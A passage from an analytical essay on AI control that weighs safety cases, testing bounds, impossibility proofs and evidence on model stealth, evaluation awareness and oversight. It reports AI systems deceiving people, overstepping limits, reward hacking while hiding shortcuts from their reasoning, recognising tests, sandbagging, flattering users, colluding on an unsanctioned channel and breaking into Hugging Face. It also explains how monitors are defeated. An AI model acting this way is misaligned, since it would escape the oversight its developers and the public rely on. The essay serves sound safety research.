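The rule also depends on two conditions, and tests of AI systems easily violate both. The first is that the trials are independent. Suppose the testers write 30 tasks and produce 100 variations of each by changing names and numbers. If the agent fails on all variations of a task or on none, the 3,000 tests count as only 30 trials, and the bound is about 1 in 10.

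The trials must also be representative of real use. Suppose 1% of real tasks involve moving data between databases, the agent fails half of those, and the testers included none. The agent could pass every trial and still fail 5,000 times in a million uses, five times the supposed maximum. Similarly, according to Casper and Mindermann, OpenAI's evaluations in April 2025 reportedly missed how excessively GPT-4o flattered users, and the model went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some of them, including self-harm. Attackers widen the gap between trials and real use because they look for inputs that testers overlooked; one competition produced more than 60,000 exploits against 19 commercial systems. Trials are also unrepresentative if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently.

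Companies can get more representative trials by releasing a system to a few users first and then to more, much as drug trials expand, though any failures then affect real people. That is tolerable when a chatbot gives poor advice on spreadsheets, but not when a failure could be one of the outcomes in SB 53, such as 50 deaths. For those outcomes, testers count precursors instead, such as attempts to switch off a log, and someone has to argue how likely the harm is, given those precursors.

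### Safety cases

That argument usually takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a given use. According to Casper and Mindermann, a developer uses a safety case to model the risks, state the assumptions and argue convincingly that the system is safe. The argument must cover the system's whole life cycle, all its safeguards, and how the parts interact with each other and the outside world.

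For the coding agent, the main claim might be the earlier one, that the yearly chance of failure is below 1 in 1,000. The company could divide it into smaller claims, each with its own kind of support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The agent can reach the live service only through approved changes | Proof or inspection of the access rules |
| It rarely writes a harmful change | Test results and a statistical bound |
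| Engineers catch nearly all harmful changes | Results from harmful changes planted among ordinary ones |
| There is no other way for it to cause this failure | Expert judgement |

A safety case therefore still needs proof and statistics, and it shows where each applies and where the company has to rely on judgement. Its claims are also specific enough for a critic to refute. For example, anyone who finds another route to the live service has refuted the last claim.

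That last claim limits how small a probability the company can credibly state. Let *A* be the event that the argument is sound:

P(harm) = P(harm | *A*) P(*A*) + P(harm | not *A*) P(not *A*)

The earlier estimate for the agent, which assumed honest mistakes and an attentive reviewer, was 1 in 2,000 per year. If there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious gap, and a 10% chance of failure if it does, this adds 1 in 1,000. The total is then about 1.5 in 1,000, which exceeds the limit. To defend a limit of one in a million, with the same 10% chance of failure given a gap, the company would have to be 99.999% sure of its reasoning. Few people can honestly claim that about an argument with several steps, and the novelty of the systems makes it harder. Barrett and colleagues mention researchers who doubt that classic probabilistic methods apply to loss of control at all.

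OpenAI's framework requires the company, when it accepts a risk, to document the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold. This is useful because a safety case that doesn't state such conditions tends to stay in use after its assumptions stop being true.

### Usefulness as the second axis

A control claim includes useful work, W, because a system that is switched off passes every test for harm. A chatbot that refused every question would likewise have met xAI's limit on answering restricted questions. xAI also included harmless questions in its test set, but its release criterion set no minimum for answering them.

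False alarms from safeguards can quickly reduce useful work. Suppose agents take a million actions, of which 10 are harmful. A detector that catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would flag about 10 harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | 9,999.9 | 989,990.1 | 999,990 |
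| All actions | 10,009.8 | 989,990.2 | 1,000,000 |

The detector raises about 10,000 alarms, and about 10 of them are real. If an engineer needs five minutes to review each alarm, reviewing them all takes more than 800 hours. A better detection rate would hardly help, because the detector already misses an average of only 0.1 harmful actions out of about 10. To make half the alarms real, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000, which is close to the share of actions that are harmful.

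The company could save the engineers' time by letting every alarm stop the agent automatically, but many harmless tasks would then stop before they were finished. The detector flags only 1% of harmless actions, but an agent may take 100 actions to finish one task. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one during such a task is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A chatbot with the same detector would lose only 1% of its harmless answers.

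### Choosing a point, and who should choose it

Most detectors can be stricter or more lenient, and each setting gives a different combination of harm and usefulness. If checking an action costs *c*, and checking a harmful one prevents a loss of *L*, a check is worth its cost whenever

probability that the action is harmful > *c*/*L*

With *c* = $10 and *L* = $1 million, the company should check any action with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful. The detector is well worth using by this measure, because its alarms cost about $100,000 to check and prevent losses of about $9.9 million, even though 99.9% of them are false. The calculation assumes that an engineer takes the thousandth false alarm as seriously as the first. There is little reason to expect this, given the record of people supervising automation.

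If *L* is the end of civilisation, the rule gives no practical guidance, because almost any suspicion then justifies almost any precaution. A fixed limit is attractive partly because it avoids this problem. People first decide what chance of catastrophe they will tolerate, and then get as much useful work from the AI as they can without exceeding that chance.

Anthropic has moved from a fixed limit towards weighing risks against benefits. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". Since February 2026, its policy has instead required reports on whether the benefits to the world justify the risks. The two approaches can lead to different choices. Suppose one system brings benefits of $1 billion with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, and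 another brings $20 billion with a 1 in 1,000 chance of the same disaster. A limit of 1 in 5,000 permits only the first. Weighing risks against benefits favours the second, whose expected net benefit is $19 billion against $0.9 billion, and can justify almost any finite risk if the system is useful enough.

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one paused while the others went ahead without strong precautions, it argues, the least careful would set the pace of development. The argument has force, but it also shows why a limit for each company is not enough. Suppose twelve developers each keep their yearly chance of causing a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, and their failures are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 1.2% per year and 11% over ten years. No developer chose that level of risk, or could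 bring it down to 1 in 1,000 per year alone.

Developers know their systems best and can revise a threshold faster than a legislature can, which is a reason to let them choose it. But they receive the revenue, while many of the people at risk are not their customers. SB 53 may also discourage strict promises, because a company that sets itself a demanding limit can be fined for missing it, while one with a vague framework is less likely to be fined. Anthropic itself says that third parties should ultimately decide which safety arguments are adequate.

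Regulators could not measure whether a company met a limit written into law, and they might settle for something easier to measure, as xAI did with its test scores. Still, how much risk the public should bear is a political question, and AI developers have no special authority to answer it. They do have the technical expertise to assess whether a given system stays within that risk, but they also have a stake in the answer. It would therefore make sense for legislators to set a limit, even a rough one, and for independent experts to judge the evidence. If the limit were a number, such as 1 in 10,000 per year, a developer and a reviewer who disagreed about whether the risk was below it would at least be arguing about the same claim, whereas they might mean different things by "acceptable" risk.

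## The assumption that the system far exceeds its controllers

The oldest arguments about controlling intelligent machines set no upper limit on C, the system's capability, and assume that the system will far exceed the people in charge. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that a machine may act too fast for people to intervene, so they should make sure beforehand that they have given it the purpose they really want. Five years later the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and could set off a rapid series of improvements. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how such a system might gain so much power that nobody could correct it afterwards.

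The assumption also makes the standard of success stricter. Engineers normally learn from small failures and repair the system. If the first serious failure removes people's ability to make repairs, they must get everything right in advance, so p has to be close to zero and T has no end. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) writes that for existential risks "there is no such thing as partial safety", and argues for studying the hardest case because anyone who can solve it can also handle the easier ones.

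### Limiting what a system can do, or choosing what it wants

According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's book, Bostrom divides the control problem in two. A sponsor needs the developers to carry out the sponsor's wishes, a familiar problem between employers and employees. The developers then need the AI to carry out their own wishes. They cannot rely on watching its behavior, because a system with bad aims has reason to behave well until it is strong enough to act on those aims. Bostrom therefore considers two kinds of method, which *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) lists as follows.

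| Kind | Method | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability control | Boxing | Confine the system and limit the information that goes in and out |
| | Incentives | Make it depend on rewards that people control |
| | Stunting | Run it on inferior hardware or give it inferior data |
| | Tripwires | Set triggers that shut it down if it becomes too dangerous |
| Motivation selection | Direct specification | Program in ethical rules |
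| | Domesticity | Teach it to act only within certain limits |
| | Indirect normativity | Give it a procedure for finding better moral rules |
| | Augmentation | Add AI to a system with good motives, such as a human brain |

Both kinds can fail. A system may doubt that people will deliver the promised reward, and one whose goal is to maximise happiness might destroy all life and run computer simulations of happy thoughts. IEET, a technology think tank, published a summary of the book. The summary adds that people must have their methods in place before the system becomes superintelligent, because it may be impossible to constrain afterwards.

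Bostrom treats capability control as a temporary supplement to motivation selection. A system sealed completely in a box is safe but useless, and once people act on its answers, it can affect the world through those people. The more useful work people want from the system, the more they have to loosen the limits on it. Good motives would still protect people after the system could get around every limit.

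An online essay on *option control* examines the assumption, which it says is common in discussions of alignment, that people cannot realistically limit a superintelligence's options. The impossibility proofs seem to give a reason for this assumption. If such limits did leave a system with no option that gave it a non-trivial chance of taking over, its motives would no longer matter for preventing a takeover, though people would still have to get it to do useful work.

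### The halting-problem proof

Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) start from a favourable case in which people have written down exactly how to keep a superintelligence from harming anyone. They call a machine containable if some strategy blocks it when it would harm people and lets it run otherwise. Without the second condition, blocking everything would qualify. Such a strategy needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly determines, for any program R and input D, whether running R on D would harm people.

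The proof that no such procedure exists relies on the halting problem. A program halts if it eventually stops. In 1936 Alan Turing in effect proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. If there were one, someone could write a program that asks the procedure about itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts. The argument about harm has five steps:

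1. Suppose that Harm exists.
2. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation and, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. T cannot hurt anyone while it is isolated, so HaltHarm causes harm if and only if T halts on I.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. "Yes" means that T halts, and "no" means that it runs forever.
5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I, which is impossible. So Harm does not exist.

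Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence by assuming that it can run any program a general-purpose computer can run, and that at least one of its possible actions would harm people.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes an AI assistant that submits a program which checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. The conjecture has no exceptions below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program will pass any test of practical length, but a gatekeeper would have to prove the conjecture to certify the program as harmless.

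Neither the proof nor the example requires the system to be intelligent. A student could write the Goldbach program in ten lines, and the theorem covers spreadsheets and phone apps as much as superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee, confident for practical purposes that nothing terrible will happen. They doubt this confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but they say that computability theory cannot settle the question.

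### What the proof leaves possible

The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about every program, but people can still prove things about particular programs. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss the busy beaver problem, which is to find which very simple machine of a given size writes the most symbols before it halts. No procedure can solve it for every size, and when they wrote, no one had proved whether about 40 five-state machines ever halt. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all of them with a computer-checked proof.

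A gatekeeper can also turn away programs that it cannot judge. Pérez-Acle proves that it can do its job if there is a checkable list A with

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

where O contains the programs it must admit and P all those that are permitted. For example, the eBPF verifier, which screens small programs that extend the core of an operating system, admits only those it can prove safe. The cost falls on useful work. Every reliable rulebook leaves out infinitely many safe programs, including one about as long as the rulebook itself. When Pérez-Acle applied a simple safe list to small model systems, it admitted 71.9% of the safe ones with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

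Software can often intercept harm without predicting it. In the Goldbach example, the gatekeeper can run the program and block the command that opens the safe. This works if the harm is an act that software can recognise. It may fail if harm arises from a combination of acceptable acts. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together.

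In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use the same mathematics to argue that developers should build systems from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties, instead of trying to verify an arbitrary finished model. If a model always finishes running, a second program can judge each output and replace a bad one with a harmless one. The guarantee may fail when the model runs as an agent in an open-ended loop, so they propose forcing the whole system to stop after a set number of steps. They concede that the main practical difficulty is writing the program that judges the outputs.

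Alfonseca and colleagues reject such restrictions for superintelligence. They argue that people will want its help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, and that to provide it, the system must take in the state of the world and be free to compute anything. They may be right about what people will want, but people might still be able to contain a very capable system by asking less of it.

Real computers are finite, which makes the problem solvable in principle, though often not in practice. Franco and Gershenson consider testers who can only give an agent inputs and watch its responses. If its memory holds *L* entries, each a whole number from 0 to *B*, testers who want to be right about every possible agent need at least

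(*B* + 1)^*L* + *L* − 1

observations. For 100 entries with two possible values each, that is about 10³⁰. Reading the agent's full description does not remove the difficulty in the worst case.

Ordinary programs are far easier to check than the worst ones. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test of 8 steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones and a test of 32 steps missed 0.2%. A test of 128 steps missed none, at any program length. Pérez-Acle then took seven checkers that ran for less than the full time limit and wrote a program to defeat each one. Every checker was wrong about the program written against it, at every time limit tried. So the worst cases matter mainly if something is looking for them, as a hostile system far more capable than its controllers would.

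### Yampolskiy's case

Yampolskiy argues more broadly that people cannot have both complete control and complete safety. He says this holds for all four kinds of control, whether the system takes commands literally (explicit), applies common sense to them (implicit), infers what the person wants (aligned) or acts on its own judgement of what is best for them (delegated).

Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with a paradox. A system ordered to disobey cannot comply without disobeying, so no system can follow every order. This is true, but it applies equally to a soldier and has nothing to do with capability. A useful standard of control need not require obedience to contradictory orders. Shutdown instructability, for instance, requires obedience only to a request to stop. Brcic and Yampolskiy list the uncontrollability result as proved, though not rigorously, "under degenerate conditions".

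The case against delegated control is that a system acting on what wiser people would want serves those imagined people instead of us. Yampolskiy holds that people are neither safe nor in control if their values differ at all from a superintelligence's. This is too strong as a general rule, since patients are often safe with surgeons whose values differ from theirs. It becomes plausible if the system can act on the difference and nobody can stop it, which again assumes that the system is far more capable than its controllers.

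Yampolskiy gives no separate proof for implicit and aligned control, and describes them as compromises that guarantee neither control nor safety. Yet most people would want these kinds of control. Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as the failure of one of these two, and set aside explicit and delegated control as too problematic to aim for. Yampolskiy concedes that a system at the right point between the extremes could be very beneficial and "present only a limited degree of risk".

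Yampolskiy's remaining evidence consists partly of results from other fields, including the law of requisite variety, and partly of the problem posed by malicious users. A system that obeys malicious users is dangerous, while one that refuses them also limits everyone else's control. That conflict is real, but it concerns who should have control, and societies already settle similar conflicts over cars and medicines without giving up control of either.

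### If people accept a small risk

Much less of the impossibility argument remains once people accept a small probability of harm. It is still true that no general method can certify every safe system and that a clean test record is never a proof. Kang and Kim (2026) prove in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that better AI does not remove the limit on testing. A better searcher finds more flaws, but if it must stop after a computable number of attempts, it will still find none in infinitely many flawed programs.

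Franco and Gershenson do not claim that safe agents are impossible to build, and they discuss several weaker standards. By one of them, an agent is safe if, for inputs drawn from its expected use,

P(dangerous request within *h* steps) < ε

This is close to a control claim, with ε as the tolerated probability and *h* as the period. Another standard limits the chance of a first dangerous request at each step. If that chance is at most one in a million, a task of 10,000 steps has at most about a 1% chance of producing a dangerous request. Franco and Gershenson expect such standards to give weak guarantees, because they either take a lot of resources to verify or are easy to cheat.

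Defenders of the uncontrollability thesis can build on that by arguing that a probability estimated from ordinary use is poor evidence about a system that chooses when to misbehave. A system far more capable than its testers would find the rare cases they missed. If another AI does the checking, people must then know that they can trust it. Even a trustworthy checker would have limits. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves that a deterministic system that is accurate and trusted cannot match people at determining whether a given program halts on a given input. Defenders can also argue that even a small risk may be unacceptable if the harm is extinction.

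I find this reply convincing against safety claims based on testing, but less so against claims based on hard limits, such as a system having no connection to the machines it could damage. Whether a superintelligence could get around every such limit depends on engineering and on how capable it is. The halting problem does not help answer that question, so the relaxed argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that the system far exceeds its controllers.

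### Who still needs the assumption, and how anyone could tell that it was true

Many current proposals don't assume that the system far exceeds its controllers. Company frameworks set thresholds for particular capabilities, and work on AI control in the narrow sense usually assumes a system that is dangerous but still limited. Russell's version of the control problem does depend on the assumption, because he defines the problem in terms of machines more powerful than people. Bostrom's reason for ranking control over a system's motives above limits on what it can do also depends on it, as does the argument that nobody should build superintelligence because nobody could control it. The off-switch game and Thornley's training method require only an agent that can influence its own shutdown, though they matter most if ordinary off switches no longer work.

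Alfonseca and colleagues suggest that people may not know when superintelligence has arrived, since no procedure can decide for every program whether it is superintelligent. But this theorem, too, rules out only a general procedure. A system can reveal an ability by using it once, but no number of failures proves that it lacks the ability. It is therefore easier to show that a system exceeds its controllers in some respect than to show that it doesn't.

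Such evidence came from mathematics in October 2026. Kang and Kim recount that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts of its results. Few if any people could produce so much new mathematics across so many areas. But people can judge many of the results, because they come with formal proofs that Lean, a proof-checking program, can verify line by line. The checker does not need to be as capable as the system that wrote the proof. In proof-carrying code, likewise, each program comes with a proof of safety that a simple checker accepts or rejects. This method is hard to apply to AI control because people can seldom define a harmful outcome as exactly as they can define a valid proof.

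The assumption therefore holds only if the system is better than people at a task and people, even with all their tools, can neither check its work nor limit its effects. One sign would be expert reviewers repeatedly missing harmful flaws planted in a system's work, even with ample time and help from other AI systems. Another would be a system repeatedly getting past limits that its overseers had strong reasons to trust. A single escape, such as the one by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, is weaker evidence because it may show only that one environment was not secure enough for that system.

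Forecasts are of limited help in judging this assumption. Those made in late 2026 differ by about a decade on when AI will surpass the best human experts in every field, and even a correct date would not show how good people's methods of checking and limiting AI will be by then.

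## The assumption that the system is dangerous but still limited

Research on AI control in the narrow sense allows for a system that works against its overseers. It assumes that the system can cause serious harm but cannot yet defeat every safeguard, so it assumes a less capable system than Bostrom and Yampolskiy do. Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, quotes the field's founders as limiting their claim to "early transformatively useful AIs". They argue that companies can put adequate safeguards in place for these systems without a fundamental research breakthrough.

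The chance of deliberate harm is a product of two factors:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

The first factor depends on the system's motives, which nobody can measure well, so control researchers set it to 1, assuming that the system will try. In the earlier example of the coding agent, the engineer missed 1 in 10 of the harmful changes that an adversary would favour. If the company withdraws the agent as soon as it catches one attempt, the agent gets a single try, and the yearly chance of failure is 1 in 10. To bring that below 1 in 1,000, the company must add safeguards or show that the agent cannot find changes that the engineer misses so often.

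Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, built a safety case for Google's Gemini models on this idea. They argue that a model, whatever its aims, could do severe harm by covertly pursuing them only if it had both stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to reason about oversight and get around it, and situational awareness is the ability to work out and use facts about itself and its surroundings. They use five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and conclude that a model that fails them very probably could not scheme successfully in real use.

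This argument from inability can fail in two ways. There may be a route to harm that needs neither ability, or a model may have an ability but fail the test for it. For example, a model that deliberately underperforms would look safer than it is. Testers can train the model further on the test tasks to bring out ability it has not shown, but they cannot be certain they have brought out all of it. The reliability of the test results therefore still depends on the model's motives, even though the argument does not mention them.

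### Five inabilities

Control proposals usually rely on some combination of the following.

| The system cannot… | If it could, this would become unreliable |
|---|---|
| act for long without anyone noticing | Logs, alarms and investigations |
| plan something complex without writing out its reasoning | Monitoring of the written reasoning |
| tell tests from real use | Tests of what it can do and what it tends to do |
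| coordinate with copies of itself | Using one copy to check another |
| outdo its overseers by a wide margin | Review of its work by people or weaker models |

A company whose engineers read every line of an agent's code depends less on the agent's written reasoning than one whose engineers read only a sample. But a system that can tell tests from real use could hide its capacity for stealth from testers, so losing confidence in one inability can undermine the evidence for another.

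### Acting unnoticed

Suppose an agent's hidden project requires *n* actions, and overseers notice each one with probability *d*, independently of the others. The project stays hidden with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ. With 500 actions and a 1% chance of detection per action, this probability is 0.7%. If the agent becomes ten times better at hiding each action, *d* falls to 0.1% and the probability rises to 61%. An assumption that was safe for one model can therefore fail badly for a moderately better one, especially since a stealthy agent would not choose its actions at random.

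The broadest evidence from 2026 comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start what it calls a rogue deployment, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

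METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did much worse on problems that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an adversary. METR drew on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

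On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. On opportunity, it found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher standing in for an AI model inside Anthropic defeated the existing monitors with modest effort, although monitoring the researcher's notes would have exposed the plan almost immediately.

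METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. It also concluded that they lacked the means to make these highly robust, because they could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. The reassuring part is an argument from inability, since METR did not find that the agents lacked a motive. It also assumes that someone at the company suspects a problem, since otherwise nobody would investigate or try to shut a deployment down.

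METR had more access and editorial independence than in its earlier work with companies, but it says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, so readers cannot know whether another company took part and left. Participants could also redact what they had shared. METR held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

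### Planning without readable reasoning

Most of the strongest models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. An overseer who reads these steps may notice a harmful plan before the model carries it out. This works only if the model needs to write the plan down and what it writes reveals the plan.

To test whether a model needs to write out its reasoning, researchers give it the same problems with and without room to do so and compare the scores. METR did this on four benchmarks and found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks. The design of each company's most capable model also gave METR reason to expect this, since it made long chains of step-by-step reasoning impossible without writing. This design limit is firmer evidence than a low test score, because a model cannot fake it. However, a company can change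 the design, and the design does not ensure that a model's written reasoning is candid.

An error at Google showed how training can make a model's written reasoning less revealing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task's measure without doing what the measure was meant to check. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning became 61% less frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

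If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the model would have taken 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it mentioned in its reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80, and the number it did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen slightly fewer shortcuts, even though the model was taking more. In a comparable run in which the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

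The four companies in METR's study told METR that they did not intentionally train their models' reasoning to look legible. Google's case shows that this assurance does not cover accidental training. The result comes from one small run, and the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so the run does not show that written reasoning is useless to overseers.

Researchers can also measure how well a model controls what appears in its reasoning when asked to. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro's ability to do this is very strong, stronger than that of any other current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark did not yet exist. A company could therefore have assumed in good faith that the model lacked this ability.

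### Telling tests from real use

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Testers usually measure it by counting how often the model mentions being tested in its reasoning, but they can also look for signs in its internal activity. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. The rate was highest in the scenarios that matter most for control, such as those about resisting shutdown or working with high autonomy.

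Casper and Mindermann report that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The model said so often that it might be in a test that Apollo concluded the test results could not provide reliable evidence of alignment.

Suspecting a test helps a model misbehave without being caught only if it does so more often in tests than in real tasks. If it suspects a test in 29% of tests and also in 29% of real tasks, its suspicion does not distinguish the two. Testers need both rates to measure whether a model can tell tests from real tasks, and the figure for Mythos covers only tests.

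The loss of evidence is easier to estimate. In the earlier calculation, 3,000 clean trials put an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. If testers discard the 29% in which the model suspected a test, 2,130 remain and the bound rises only slightly, to 1.4 in 1,000. But if the model suspects a test in 95% of trials about shutdown, only 150 of 3,000 such trials remain, and the bound rises to 1 in 50.

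That correction works only while the model's suspicions are visible. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary on Anthropic's tests, suggests that models should remark on being tested most often when they are clever enough to notice a test but not clever enough to keep quiet about it. After that, a fall in such remarks could mean either that models notice fewer tests or that they say less about the ones they notice.

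The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that tests before release can no longer be the main basis for control, and that control should rely more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. These measures involve observing the system in real use, so they depend less on the system being unable to recognise a test. They still depend on the other inabilities in the table, above all its inability to act for long without anyone noticing.

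### Coordinating with copies

Casper and Mindermann report that leading developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, including for safety tests. The cheapest capable overseer is often another copy of the same model. If three overseers each miss 1 harmful action in 10 and their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same action only 1 time in 1,000. But if they are copies that tend to miss the same actions, the second and third may catch almost nothing that the first missed.

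Copies of a model could fail together without any agreement because they have the same blind spots. Deliberate coordination is worse, since the copies would let harmful work through and report honestly on everything else. Testers can measure shared blind spots by comparing how often a model misses flaws in its copies' work with how often it misses them in equally flawed work by a different model. To measure the ability to coordinate, they can ask separated copies to make the same choice without communicating and see how much more often than chance they match.

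A low score on that last test would not show that copies cannot coordinate if they can find a way to communicate. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board in connection with their break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. A claim that copies cannot coordinate therefore has to cover the channels open to them (D and G in the control claim) as well as the model's own abilities.

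### Outdoing the overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how far oversight weakens as the gap in ability widens. They had language models play games in which one side, Houdini, tries to defeat oversight and the other, the Guard, tries to prevent this. They rated both sides on the Elo scale from chess, on which

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400))

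where *E*_H and *E*_G are the ratings of Houdini and the Guard in that game. At equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. If Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins 1 game in 11.

They then compared these ratings with each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers, as a rough measure of general ability. From this comparison, they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger in general ability.

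| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw that Houdini planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is much higher than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. In all four games, success generally fell further as the gap widened.

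The estimates already allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Dividing the gap in ability into stages helps only if the task favours the overseer to begin with. Suppose that ratings in a game rise point for point with general ability, and that a Guard (the overseer) has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini (the system it oversees) of equal general ability. Against a system 400 points stronger, oversight then succeeds 50% of the time with one stage, 58% with two and 56% with three. Without that advantage, it succeeds 9% of the time with one stage and 6% with two.

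The games also differed in which side benefited more from greater ability. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gained more, but mainly because more capable models more often wrote a backdoor that worked. They were no better at hiding a working backdoor from the Guard. An overseer could therefore be far less capable in general than the system it oversees and still do well at a particular kind of check, and companies can choose tasks and forms of review with this in mind.

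These rates don't estimate how well any real company's safeguards would work. The models were weaker than those of 2026, and they attacked because the researchers told them to. Engels and colleagues admit that the planted flaws were often obvious to people, and that playing the part of an escaping AI is very different from escaping. Their more lasting contribution is a way to measure the gap in strength between an AI and the system monitoring it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a more realistic experiment, in which one model had to flag agents that were pursuing a second task besides their assigned one. Detection again depended on the relative strength of the agent and its monitor.

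### Why no single level describes a system

Two tests from late 2026 give almost opposite impressions of the strongest models. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The model got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. Graders first marked several of the model's answers wrong, but the mistakes turned out to be in the human solutions.

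In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model that did well at physics, averaged 65% of that standard. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings.

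The physics problems were well defined and had a final answer, whereas much of Epoch's work requires someone to decide what is worth finding out. In the spring, METR found a similar divide between work that is easy to check and work that requires judgement. A single number for capability doesn't show this difference. If C in a control claim is "no more capable than a good research assistant", GPT-6.2 Astra may be well above that level in physics but below it in Epoch's work.

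C is therefore better understood as a list of limits, one for each relevant ability. A system cannot cause the failure X if every route to X requires at least one ability that it lacks. Suppose an agent could leak customer data either by hiding a flaw in the code it writes, which takes programming skill and stealth, or by persuading an employee to send it the data. If the agent lacks the stealth to hide the flaw, only the first route is blocked. The company also needs evidence that the agent is not persuasive enough for the second, or a rule that prevents any one employee from sending the data.

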